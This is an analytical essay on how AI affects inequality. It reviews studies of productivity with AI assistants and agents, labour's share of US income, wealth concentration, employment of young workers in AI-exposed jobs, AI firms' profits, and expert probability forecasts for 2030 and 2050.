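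The guide suggests asking whether the tool or the person supplies the judgement. Novices gain most when the tool does, and experts gain most when they have to decide what to do and notice the tool's mistakes. This pattern fits most of the results, though it is easier to sort finished studies this way than to predict the result of the next one. Cruces and colleagues mention another case that fits, a university debating competition in which AI helped the stronger debaters more.

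The people who use AI well aren't always those who did well before. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had volunteers teach themselves a technical subject with either a chatbot or traditional materials. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained from the chatbot. The gains depended on skill at getting useful answers out of it, filtering them and checking them, and people who lacked that skill gained little or did worse. Giving learners maps of the main concepts made the results less unequal, so training might close part of this gap.

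### Agents that carry out whole tasks

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as finding a bug, rewriting the code and running the tests, while the user mostly gives instructions and checks the result. If the need for judgement favours experts, agents should favour them more than assistants do.

In early 2025, the research organisation METR asked 16 experienced programmers to do some tasks with AI and others without it. The tasks took about 20% longer with AI, although the programmers believed it had sped them up. A second experiment, begun in August 2025 with newer tools, gave unreliable results because many programmers refused to work without AI (METR, 2026). Their absence probably makes AI look less useful than it is, so the earlier slowdown is poor evidence about current agents.

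Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers and compared those who adopted AI with similar programmers a year earlier. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The effect was larger for programmers who had been less active, but this may not mean that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger programmers, because an inactive programmer may be an expert with little time for public projects. Finished releases rose by only 30%, apparently because people still had to review the code and decide what to ship.

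Other evidence suggests that experienced workers gain more. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises a study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, who compared 24 organisations that had access to a coding agent with eight that didn't. The agent increased the amount of code teams added to their products by 39%. Programmers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often, whereas beginners had accepted more from older line-completion tools. LeadDev adds that experienced programmers more often asked the agent to plan or explain. The acceptance rates are only a hint that experienced programmers gain more, because accepting more code isn't the same as producing more.

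*Who the Agent Rewards* also describes Anthropic's study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Sessions in which the user seemed a novice at the task achieved a verified success about 15% of the time, against 28–33% for the others. Everyone in the data had the agent, so we can't tell from these figures whether it widened the gap between novices and experts. If novices would have succeeded 2% of the time without it and experts 25%, the agent would have narrowed the gap. People in most other occupations succeeded at coding nearly as often as software engineers did, which is a kind of levelling between occupations.

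Two randomised experiments with AI agents examined other questions. In one, Alibaba let an agent handle some standard customer chats under human supervision in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results for 647 workers. Chats became shorter, but customers gave much lower ratings to the kind of chat the agent handled. Workers could usually rescue a chat when the agent met a technical problem, though they were less successful when the customer was already angry. The study focuses on these rescues rather than on which workers gained.

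Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, found that people finished a programming task faster with an agent but understood the code less well and weren't prepared to extend it on their own. That matters especially for novices, who usually become experts by doing the work. In the Argentinian experiment, too, heavy AI users did much better afterwards only if they had also worked hard on the task themselves.

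The levelling effect has held for assistants that help with short, self-contained tasks, but it reversed for business owners who needed open-ended advice. Expertise still helps when people use agents, but most of the evidence comes from usage records, which can't show whether novices or experts gain more compared with working without agents. The effect could also change direction again, since Cruces and colleagues cite a model in which better AI may first raise inequality among workers and then lower it, or the reverse.

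### Why equal performance need not mean equal pay

Suppose a firm employs ten expert writers and ten novices. An expert writes ten reports a day and a novice writes five. Clients pay $40 a report, of which the writer gets $30 and the firm keeps $10. A free AI tool then lets experts write 12 reports a day and novices 10, so experts are now 1.2 times as productive as novices, down from twice. Pay could change in several ways.

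| | Expert's daily pay | Novice's daily pay | Novices employed | Firm's daily income after pay | Price of a report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | $300 | $150 | 10 | $1,500 | $40 |
| Clients buy every extra report at the old price | $360 | $300 | 10 | $2,200 | $40 |
| The same, but the firm fixes daily pay at the old level | $300 | $150 | 10 | $4,300 | $40 |
| New writers and firms enter, and prices fall | $180 | $150 | 10 | $2,200 | $25 |
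| Clients want no more reports than before | $360 | $300 | 3 | $1,500 | $40 |

The performance gap is the same in every row after the first. When clients buy everything at the old price, novices' pay doubles and the pay gap narrows as much as the performance gap. When daily pay is fixed, the firm keeps the whole gain. When new writers enter, pay becomes more equal because the experts lose $120 a day. The novices are no better off, and clients get the benefit.

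In the last row, the experts can write 120 of the 150 reports, so the firm needs only three novices. A survey of the remaining workers would show a narrow pay gap. If we include the seven novices who lost their jobs, novices earn $90 a day on average, a quarter of what an expert earns.

Noy and Zhang explain what makes each outcome more likely. Customers might buy much more programming if it were cheaper, while companies may not want many more advertisements. If only an expert can check AI's work, expertise stays scarce and experts' pay may rise. If basic knowledge is enough, many more people can do the job, and "wages could fall even as productivity rises". In Jackson and Kanik's model, training fewer of the workers AI can replace wouldn't narrow the pay gap between them and the engineers who build AI.

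The support agents' contracts give a rough idea of how much of the productivity gain novices might keep. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20–40% of an agent's pay. If the weakest agents' bonuses had risen in line with their 36% higher output, their total pay would have risen by 7–14%, and the firm or its customers would have kept the rest of the gain. This estimate assumes the firm didn't raise its targets. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or hiring.

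The Argentinian experiment unintentionally shows how much AI's effect on pay depends on the pay rule. For simplicity and fairness, the researchers ranked people only against others with the same level of education and the same access to AI. They paid the top third of each group in full, the middle third half, and the bottom third nothing. AI greatly improved the less educated group's work but couldn't change its average pay, which the rule had fixed in advance. Many employers also award a fixed pot of bonuses by rank.

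Inequality can also fall within an occupation while rising between occupations. Noy and Zhang's participants earned about $70,000 a year on average. If a writing tool made the weakest of them as productive as the strongest, and their pay rose, the gap between them and cleaners or cooks would widen. The assistant for support agents improved the written English of those outside the United States, so firms might hire more Filipinos and fewer Americans. That could reduce inequality between the two countries while increasing it within the United States.

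### What a trial leaves out

Trials hold the rest of the economy constant, so they measure a tool's effect on a task well but can mislead us about pay. Suppose researchers ran a trial after new writers had entered the market and pay had fallen to $15 a report. Novices with AI would earn $150 a day and novices without it $75, so the researchers would correctly conclude that AI doubled a novice's pay. But novices also earned $150 a day before AI existed. The fall in price affected both groups, so comparing them can't reveal it.

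Most trials are also short. Alibaba's two trials lasted four weeks and 17 days, and the company gave each tool to all its agents the day after the trial ended. It paid workers the usual rate for standard chats even when the AI did the work, so they kept part of the gain, but a company can lower that rate once the technology is established. A trial among existing staff also cannot show whether a firm will hire fewer beginners next year, so economists look for that effect in national employment data.

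These studies also don't measure the effects of ownership. If an assistant learns from the best agents' chats, the firm that sells it may profit from their skill for years, whichever agents become more productive, and a trial of the assistant doesn't record that profit.

Cheap tools could spread ownership mainly through new firms, and there is some evidence on these from outside the trials. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new applications in four large online stores, including Apple's and Google's, has risen since mid-2025, as more people have become able to make them. But people's total use of new applications in their first three months hasn't risen, and a larger share of them attract almost no users. Use could grow as people discover the new applications, and the figures don't cover software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses.

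## What the statistics show so far: income, wealth and use of AI

In the third quarter of 2026, American employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which reports Commerce Department data. 2026 will probably be the first year since records began in 1929 that employees receive less than half. Young people are also finding fewer jobs in the occupations that AI can help with, and the richest 1% of households own a larger share of wealth than at any time since the Federal Reserve's figures began in 1989. These figures fit the story of a few rich owners and many people with little, but AI has probably had only a small effect on the best known of them.

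### Labour's share of income

Most of the decline in the labor share came before ChatGPT was released. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series for nonfarm businesses, the easiest to follow over time, the share stayed near 63% through the late twentieth century, according to *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026), and 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, which the Bureau reports is the lowest since the series began in 1947. The New York Fed post estimates the fall since the pandemic at 1.6 points. The share was therefore around 55% just before the pandemic, and eight or nine of the eleven points lost since 2000 had already been lost by then.

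Weaker unions and factories moving abroad explain some of the earlier fall, according to GDN Online. New York Fed economists also mention rising markups and the growth of "superstar" firms, which earn large profits with relatively few staff.

They then ask whether the fall in labour's share since the pandemic is new. In the decades before 2000, the share usually rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. The path since 2020 looks similar so far. They also find that business had not shifted towards industries that pay out little of their revenue in wages, and that the whole fall happened within industries. They conclude that the decline looks like earlier ones.

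That is a reasonable reading, but their method is poorly suited to detecting an effect of AI. Their comparison of industries stops in 2024, when few firms had reorganised around AI, and automation would also appear as a fall within industries. The late rise that the older pattern predicts hasn't happened either, more than six years after the 2020 recession.

Prices matter too, because of how the share is built:

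labour share = hourly pay ÷ (output per hour × price of output)

Labour's share falls whenever hourly pay grows more slowly than productivity and prices combined. In the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay and benefits rose at an annual rate of 4.0% and productivity at 2.1%. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) reports that GDP grew at a rate of 8.0% before adjusting for inflation and 1.5% after, so the price of output rose at a rate of about 6%. At those rates, labour's share should have dropped by about 0.6 points in three months, which is most of the fall the Bureau of Labor Statistics first announced. Consumer prices rose at a rate of 5.3%, or 3.6% without food and energy. AI is unlikely to have caused much of that inflation.

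The third quarter looks more like automation. Output grew at a rate of 3.7% while hours worked barely rose, so productivity grew at a rate of 3.6%. Hourly pay grew at only 2.9%. But productivity varies a lot from quarter to quarter, and over the whole year it grew by 2.1%, close to its average of 2.2% since 1947. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, productivity should be growing unusually fast. Hourly pay grew about half as fast as productivity over the year, by 1.0% after inflation.

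Small movements also deserve little weight because statisticians keep revising the figures. In September, Crosby gave the second-quarter share as 52.8%, then the lowest on record. The Bureau later raised its estimate of pay for that quarter, so the third quarter's 53.0% became the record low.

*The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (Long, 2026) disputes that shareholders have gained what workers lost. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68%, while taxes on production and imports grew by 87% and rental income by 92%. After-tax profits grew by 113%, but dividends and interest grew by only 52%, because companies kept most of the extra profit to reinvest.

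Long is right that governments and property owners took part of the difference. The point about dividends is much weaker, because profit that a company keeps still belongs to its shareholders. It makes their shares more valuable, and they can sell some whenever they want cash. By the figures Long quotes, companies earned roughly 24 cents of profit for each dollar of wages in 2015 and 30 cents in 2026.

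### Wealth and share prices

The wealth figures fit the story better. Every quarter the Federal Reserve estimates how household wealth is divided between groups by combining national totals with a survey of what families own. The richest 1% held 30.8% in the third quarter of 2024 and 31.7% a year later, according to *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*, a series on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data website. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, November 2026) puts the latest figure at 32.5%, compared with 2.3% for the poorer half of households.

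Since 2019, the wealth of the top 0.1% has more than doubled, to an average of over $200 million, while the wealth of the rest of the top 1% has grown by 68% (Osmonbekov 2026, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*).

The same accounts show that the top tenth held about 68% of household wealth in the third quarter of 2025. Barr's speech cites them for a figure of 59%, which seems to be a mistake. The top 1% had $54.5 trillion, according to FRED's *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*, so all households together had about $172 trillion. The next 9% had $63.0 trillion, or 37% of the total, according to FRED's *Net Worth Held by the 90th to 99th Wealth Percentiles*.

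Wealth inequality has recently risen after levelling off for several years, and Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) names three years of strong stock market gains as the main cause. Households now have a record 33% of their wealth in shares, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

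A rough calculation shows how strongly share prices affect the measure. It starts from the 33% and keeps the earlier assumption that the top 1% own 54% of all shares, the next 9% own 39% and everyone else owns 7%. Only the price of shares changes.

| Share of household wealth | Third quarter of 2025 | If shares rose 20% | If shares fell 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1% | 31.7% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
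| Next 9% | 36.7% | 36.8% | 36.5% |
| Everyone else | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.3% |

A 20% rise adds 1.4 points to the top 1%'s share, which is most of its gain since 2024. A 20% fall would reduce the share by slightly more, making wealth more equal without making anyone richer.

AI's influence on wealth inequality therefore depends on how much of the stock market's rise is due to AI. In September 2025, Michael Cembalest of JP Morgan Asset Management estimated that AI-related companies had produced about 75% of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared. If that still holds, AI accounts for roughly one point of the 1.7-point rise in the top 1%'s share. That figure is probably too high, since Microsoft and Amazon count as AI-related but also make money from office software and online shopping.

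Even that one point is partly a prediction, because share prices reflect the profits that investors expect over many years. If AI falls short of those expectations, this part of the rise will disappear. In the first quarter of 2026, the top 1%'s wealth fell by 0.6%. The Fed's survey runs only every three years, so the Fed estimates who owns what between surveys, and the quarterly changes depend heavily on asset prices.

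Most of the concentration of wealth is older than AI. The top 1% held about 23% of wealth in 1989. Their share has since risen by about ten percentage points, nearly eight of which came by the third quarter of 2024.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI is already taking jobs, it seems to be taking ones that would have gone to people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for firms with over 26 million workers. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how many of the job's tasks a language model could speed up, and follows the same firms over time.

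Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. The exposed occupations have about 19% fewer young workers than they would if they had kept pace with the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 in 2022).

The first version of the study, in August 2025, made headlines with a decline of 13%. That figure came from a different calculation, which removed changes affecting a whole firm. The simpler method would have given 15% at the time, so the gap has widened by four points in a year. Comparing 13% with 19% exaggerates the change.

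Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Young workers' employment fell most where people hand whole tasks to AI, and was flat or rising where AI mainly helps the worker. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* similarly finds that fewer young people are moving straight into these jobs from outside the workforce, with only a slight effect on overall unemployment.

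Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them. Some of the gap opened before ChatGPT, around the pandemic. It shrinks when they compare occupations that require similar education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it isn't obvious why higher rates would hurt young workers more in jobs that AI can automate.

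In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) test the link to AI more directly, using Danish data. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers, and matched the answers to official records of everyone's pay and hours. They found the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the average effect on users' earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out effects above 2%.

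If AI were replacing young workers, it should have done so first at the employers who used it. This is the best reason to doubt that AI caused the decline, though the test has gaps. Its records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much office work. It also compares more use with less, since about 40% of workers had tried chatbots at work even where employers did nothing to promote them. Employers could also stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do that work in two years, whether or not they have adopted it yet.

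Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper based on government records, finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the industries most exposed to AI fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Hiring began to fall immediately. Tucker estimates that changes in interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline, but thinks they can't explain the sudden drop in hiring. Few firms can have reorganised around a chatbot within a few months in early 2023, when it still made many mistakes, so expectations or some other shock probably caused part of the drop.

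*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compares the recent decline among young workers with declines in earlier downturns. It measures how much worse young people did than older people in exposed industries, relative to the same difference in other industries. The recent relative decline is about 16%. Around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, when generative AI could not have been the cause, it was between 15% and 18%. In a separate household survey, the recent figure is about 12% or only 2%, depending on how Meng and Chen combine the data.

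Young people in office jobs evidently suffer whenever firms hire less. But there has been no recession since 2020, and the recent decline is larger than in most periods without a recession. Older workers in exposed industries lost jobs in the earlier episodes but don't appear to have this time. A decline as large as a recession's, but without a recession and confined to the young, is some evidence that something new is happening. AI is a plausible cause of part of it, but the Danish results suggest it isn't the whole cause.

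The implications for inequality are not obvious. Many of the people affected have degrees and would have earned good salaries, so for now the loss falls mainly outside the poorest group. Karger and colleagues cite research by Davis, who found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged since late 2022 but wages had held up.

These studies don't show who benefits when a firm hires fewer juniors. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks at work, and that users' pay hardly changed on average. Employers might have gained, but the researchers' data on firms' finances stopped in 2022. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for people who changed occupation after taking up chatbots than for other workers, but too few people did this to move the average.

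### Where the profits are

The largest profits from AI so far have gone to the chipmaker Nvidia. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, it earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, or 56 cents of every dollar of sales. Anthropic, which makes some of the most capable models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, but made an operating loss of $567 million, according to its securities filing.

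Nvidia's profit is large enough to affect labour's share of US income. Its quarterly profit has roughly doubled in a year and equals about 0.8% of the income the US economy produces in a quarter, though some of the profit arises abroad. Nvidia employs few people for its size, so when American firms spend more on its chips, a larger part of national income becomes profit. Building data centres can therefore reduce labour's share before AI replaces any workers. This effect could fade when construction slows.

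The profit also looks too large to last if Nvidia is like earlier innovators. Nordhaus found that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value they created. Nvidia earns about $260 billion a year at its current rate. If this profit were 2.2% of the value its chips create for society, that value would be nearly $12 trillion a year, more than a third of US GDP. AI almost certainly isn't that valuable yet, so Nvidia is keeping far more than the usual share.

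Rivals may copy Nvidia's chips, as they copied earlier inventions, and Google and Amazon, two of the biggest buyers of AI chips, already design their own. But programmers have spent many years writing software for Nvidia's chips, and few factories can make chips this advanced, so Nvidia's advantage could shrink more slowly than most.

Anthropic's loss does not prove that selling models is a poor business. A company can charge well above the cost of answering a customer's question and still lose money if it spends more than the difference on developing the next model. Suppose a firm takes in $17 billion, spends $8 billion on serving customers and puts $9.5 billion into research. It reports a loss of half a billion dollars, though each sale is very profitable. Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power, so some of its revenue went to the owners of data centres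 and chips.

Investors can become rich from a company that loses money. Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss for the quarter was mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Such charges usually arise because the shares the company may have to hand over have risen in value. If so, much of the paper loss is a gain for the noteholders.

For now, the evidence suggests a bottleneck in chips and real competition between models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google release models of similar quality within weeks of each other, so a customer who dislikes one company's price can switch. This would change if one firm pulled far ahead, as in one of Barr's scenarios. The gap between the best model and the next two or three would then widen, which hasn't happened so far.

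Competition between models wouldn't necessarily spread wealth, however, because the owners of the businesses that buy cheap AI may keep much of the benefit.

### Prices, free services and open models

The price of using an AI model of any given ability has fallen quickly. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of models that match GPT-3.5, the system behind the original ChatGPT, on a standard test of general knowledge. Processing a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, with such a model cost $20 in November 2022 and 7 cents by October 2024, a drop of about 280 times. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that prices had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the ability.

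This strongly supports the view that AI's benefits will spread. But while the price of last year's ability has collapsed, the price of the best available ability hasn't, and people compete with each other using the best. Companies sell their most generous subscriptions for around $200 a month. Agents that work for hours also use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question, so the cost of a task can rise even as the price of a token falls.

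Most people who use AI don't pay for it. Chatterji and colleagues reported in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) that 700 million people, about a tenth of the world's adults, used ChatGPT each week by July 2025. Free services limit how much people can use them and often provide a weaker model. The free version may be nearly as good as the paid one for a farmer with a question about a crop disease, but it may be almost useless for a programmer who needs an agent to run all day.

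Paying for AI isn't realistic in the poorest countries. The World Bank classes a country as low-income if its average yearly income is about $1,100 or less. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is more than a fifth of that. The same subscription costs about 0.3% of average income in the United States.

Open-weight models are another route to access. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run it, change it or sell access to it. The best ones are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models. They also hold down prices for people who use closed models. If several companies sell access to an open model for $1, the owner of a closed model can charge $10 only to customers who think a few months' lead is worth the extra $9. That lead is worth far more to a hedge fund than to a school.

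This protection is limited because the largest open models need expensive chips to run. Most countries have few of these chips, so users there still depend on foreign data centres. The protection also relies on a handful of developers continuing to give away models that cost them a great deal to make.

### Who uses AI, and how much

Within the United States, AI use rises sharply with education. Barr cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with a high-school education or less. Some of this gap reflects different jobs, since a lawyer has more use for a chatbot than a roofer does. Barr points out that the gap's effect on workers depends on how AI changes their work. The roofer is better off left out if AI mostly replaces people, but he falls behind if it makes them more productive.

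Use of AI also varies by employer. In Denmark, 93% of workers in exposed occupations had used chatbots at work if their employer encouraged it, provided a tool and trained them. Where employers did none of these, about 40% had. Nearly anyone can get a chatbot, but far fewer workplaces train staff to use it or reorganise work around it.

AI has spread across countries faster than any earlier technology. OpenAI reported that by May 2025 ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. But a country that starts from a low base can have faster growth and still fall further behind. If use rises from 1% to 3% of people in one country and from 30% to 45% in another, it triples in the first and grows by half in the second, yet the gap widens from 29 to 42 percentage points.

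Microsoft's estimates for 2025, published in January 2026, show a milder version of this problem.

| Working-age people using generative AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| North relative to South | 1.75 times | 1.75 times |

Microsoft described this as a widening divide. The gap did widen in percentage points, but it stayed the same in relative terms. Neither row shows poorer countries catching up.

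These figures count anyone who uses AI at all, so they are a poor measure of how much people use it. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 compared countries' use of its Claude models. Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected for its working-age population, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times. On average, a country with 1% higher income per person used Claude 0.7% more per person. At that rate, a country with ten times the income per person would use it about five times as much per person (10^0.7 ≈ 5).

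Claude use is an imperfect guide to AI use overall, because Claude is relatively expensive and popular with programmers, and people in poorer countries may prefer free or Chinese alternatives. Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot with open weights, was two to four times as popular in Africa as elsewhere. Anthropic's next report on the subject, in January 2026, found no sign that low-use countries were catching up, although use had become more even between American states.

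AI now reaches poor countries almost as soon as rich ones, but poor countries still use it less intensively. Most technologies of the twentieth century followed the same pattern. The evidence on intensity covers little more than a year and comes from companies that sell AI, so the gap could look different once somebody measures use of all the models together.

International organisations worry about the consequences if the gap persists. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income ones. The IMF working paper *The Global Impact of AI* (2025) modelled growth gains more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries. The UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), which focuses on Asia and the Pacific, warns that AI could reverse about half a century of narrowing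 differences between countries. These are estimates and warnings about the future, and no income statistics yet show AI making poor countries fall further behind.

### Wide use and concentrated ownership

Mobile phones spread widely in Mexico while Carlos Slim grew rich from selling the service, and AI could likewise spread widely while making its owners rich. Suppose a billion people each get $300 worth of help a year from an AI service and pay an average of $30 for it. Together they are better off by $270 billion a year. The company receives $30 billion and keeps $10 billion as profit. If the richest tenth of households own 93% of its shares and the richest 1% own 54%, the richest tenth get $9.3 billion of that profit, including $5.4 billion for the richest 1%.

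In Bayraktar's model, a low-skilled household that loses pay to automation can recover part of the loss if it owns a share of the profits. Most low-paid households own almost no shares, so they would depend entirely on cheaper or better services to offset lost pay.

Investors who expected the company in this example to earn $10 billion every year, and wanted a 5% return, would value it at $200 billion. The wealth accounts would include that whole sum as soon as investors formed the expectation, mostly as wealth of the top tenth. The $270 billion of benefit to users would never appear in the wealth accounts, and hardly any of it would appear in national income, because people don't pay for it.

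## Probability forecasts of inequality under AI

Share prices reflect what investors expect AI companies to earn, but they don't show how probable a more unequal future is. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues put that question directly to 69 economists, 52 AI professionals from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. The questionnaire took about eight hours, and the economists earned $100 an hour.

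### What people had to forecast

Respondents gave forecasts for 2030 and 2050. They first gave their overall view, then said what they would expect if AI progress by the end of 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid.

In the slow case, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate case, AI can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid case, AI outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

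AI counted as having an ability only if it could perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The descriptions covered what AI could do, so respondents had to judge how quickly firms would use it. Respondents also estimated the probability that a panel of experts would pick each scenario as the best match for the world in 2030. On average, economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%.

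### What they expected

The main measure of inequality was the share of US wealth that the richest tenth of households own, which was 71.2% in 2023.

| | Average probability of rapid progress | Top 10% wealth share in 2050 | The same if progress is rapid | Typical 80% range if progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 14% | 75% | 80% | 70–85% |
| AI professionals | 16% | 75% | 80% | 70–90% |
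| Superforecasters | 13% | 74.5% | 75% | 65–85% |
| General public | 18% | 75% | 80% | 73–85% |

The economists' overall forecast is for modest change. They expected 73.2% in 2030, the same share as in 2013 and 2014. Their 75% for 2050 implies a rise of about 0.14 points a year, compared with 0.22 points a year between 1985 and 2023, though that period began at a low point. Under rapid progress they expected a bigger change, to 80%, a level Karger and colleagues note was last seen in 1939.

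The typical economist's low figure for 2050 was 69%, so a fall in inequality was well within the range. Fitting a bell curve to the low and middle figures gives about a one in five chance that wealth will be more equal in 2050 than in 2023. For superforecasters, the same method gives nearly one in three under rapid progress, which they thought would barely change the share.

Economists expected workers' share of income to fall from 55.5% to 50% by 2050, or to 45% if AI progress is rapid. AI professionals expected 40% in the rapid case. These levels aren't comparable with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure of 53.0% because the starting points differ.

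Economists also expected median household income to rise after inflation, from $80,610 in 2023 to $93,175 in 2050, or to $100,000 with rapid AI progress. The AI professionals expected $95,000 in the rapid case.

The economists expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year around 2050, or 3.5% if AI progress is rapid. According to Karger and colleagues, this would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 in the rapid case than in the economists' overall forecast. But the median household's income would be only 7% higher.

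A similar calculation works for wealth. Suppose wealth grows in line with output, so that the nation's wealth in 2050 is 100 units in the overall forecast and 125 with rapid progress. The poorer nine tenths would own 25% of 100 in the first case and 20% of 125 in the second, which is 25 units either way, so the richest tenth would receive all the extra wealth from rapid progress. This is only a rough picture because it combines answers to separate questions, but it is closer to the popular story of an unequal future than a rise in the richest tenth's share from 75% to 80% sounds.

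### How the forecasts compare with the dramatic scenarios

The economists and CitriniResearch agree on the direction of change but not on its speed.

| | Citrini memo, June 2028 | Economists, 2030, rapid progress | Economists, 2050, rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment | 10.2% | 6% | 6% |
| Fall in labour's share of income | 10 points in four years | 3.5 points | 10.5 points |
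| Economic growth | Recession | 3.3% a year | 3.5% a year |
| Median household income | Not given | $87,000 | $100,000 |

The memo's ten-point fall in labour's share is therefore about what economists expect under rapid progress, but they expect it to take 25 years. A slow fall gives people time to retire, retrain or vote for different taxes, and probably wouldn't cause a wave of mortgage defaults.

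Treating the economists' pooled forecasts for 2030 as bell curves gives about a 2% chance of unemployment of 10.2% or higher, or 8% if progress is rapid. The true distribution probably has a longer upper tail, so these estimates are likely to be a little low.

The 6% unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Economists expected the proportion of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of this fall, or about 10 million people, to AI, and the rest mostly to ageing. If we counted those 10 million as unemployed, the rate would be about 12%, higher than the rate in the memo. Some of them might be glad to stop working, especially if they own shares, but the survey doesn't separate them from people who have given up looking for work.

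Economists also disagreed with the memo about which workers would suffer. In the rapid case, they expected white-collar jobs to stay at around 20% of the labour force, blue-collar jobs to fall from 13% to 8%, and care and service work to grow from 46% to 57%. Superforecasters thought white-collar jobs would shrink to 16%, which is closer to the memo's view.

In a later survey, from 30 November 2026, macroeconomists most often expected the next recession to start in 2029 or later, and thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause (Econbrowser, *FT-Booth Survey*, 2026). The memo describes almost the opposite, a crash that AI causes because it works so well. Share prices would probably also fall if AI spending collapsed, and since the rich own most shares, measured wealth inequality could fall in such a recession.

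### Why the experts disagree

Economists could disagree about AI's effects because they have different views of AI or different views of the economy. Karger and colleagues found that the economy mattered much more. They turned each person's low, middle and high figures into a probability curve, pooled the curves, and split the total variance into parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + Var(E[Y | R])

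Y is the outcome, such as the top 10% wealth share in 2050. R is whether progress is rapid, and I is the person forecasting. The first term measures how unsure each person is even after learning R. The next measures how far people's average forecasts differ when they assume the same R. The last measures how much learning R changes the forecast, and Karger and colleagues split it again into each person's own uncertainty about R and disagreement between people. For economists' forecasts of wealth in 2050, the results were:

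| Source of variance | Share of total |
| --- | --- |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about wealth, given the speed of AI progress | 79.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about wealth, given the speed of AI progress | 19.0% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the speed of AI progress | 1.8% |
| Disagreement between economists about the speed of AI progress | 0.1% |

The raw answers show why. The 25th percentile estimate of the chance of rapid progress was 6.7%, and the 75th was 20%. Rapid progress adds about six points to the expected wealth share, so this disagreement changes the overall forecast by less than one point. But when economists assumed rapid progress, their 25th and 75th percentile forecasts of the wealth share were 74.2% and 82%, a gap of nearly eight points.

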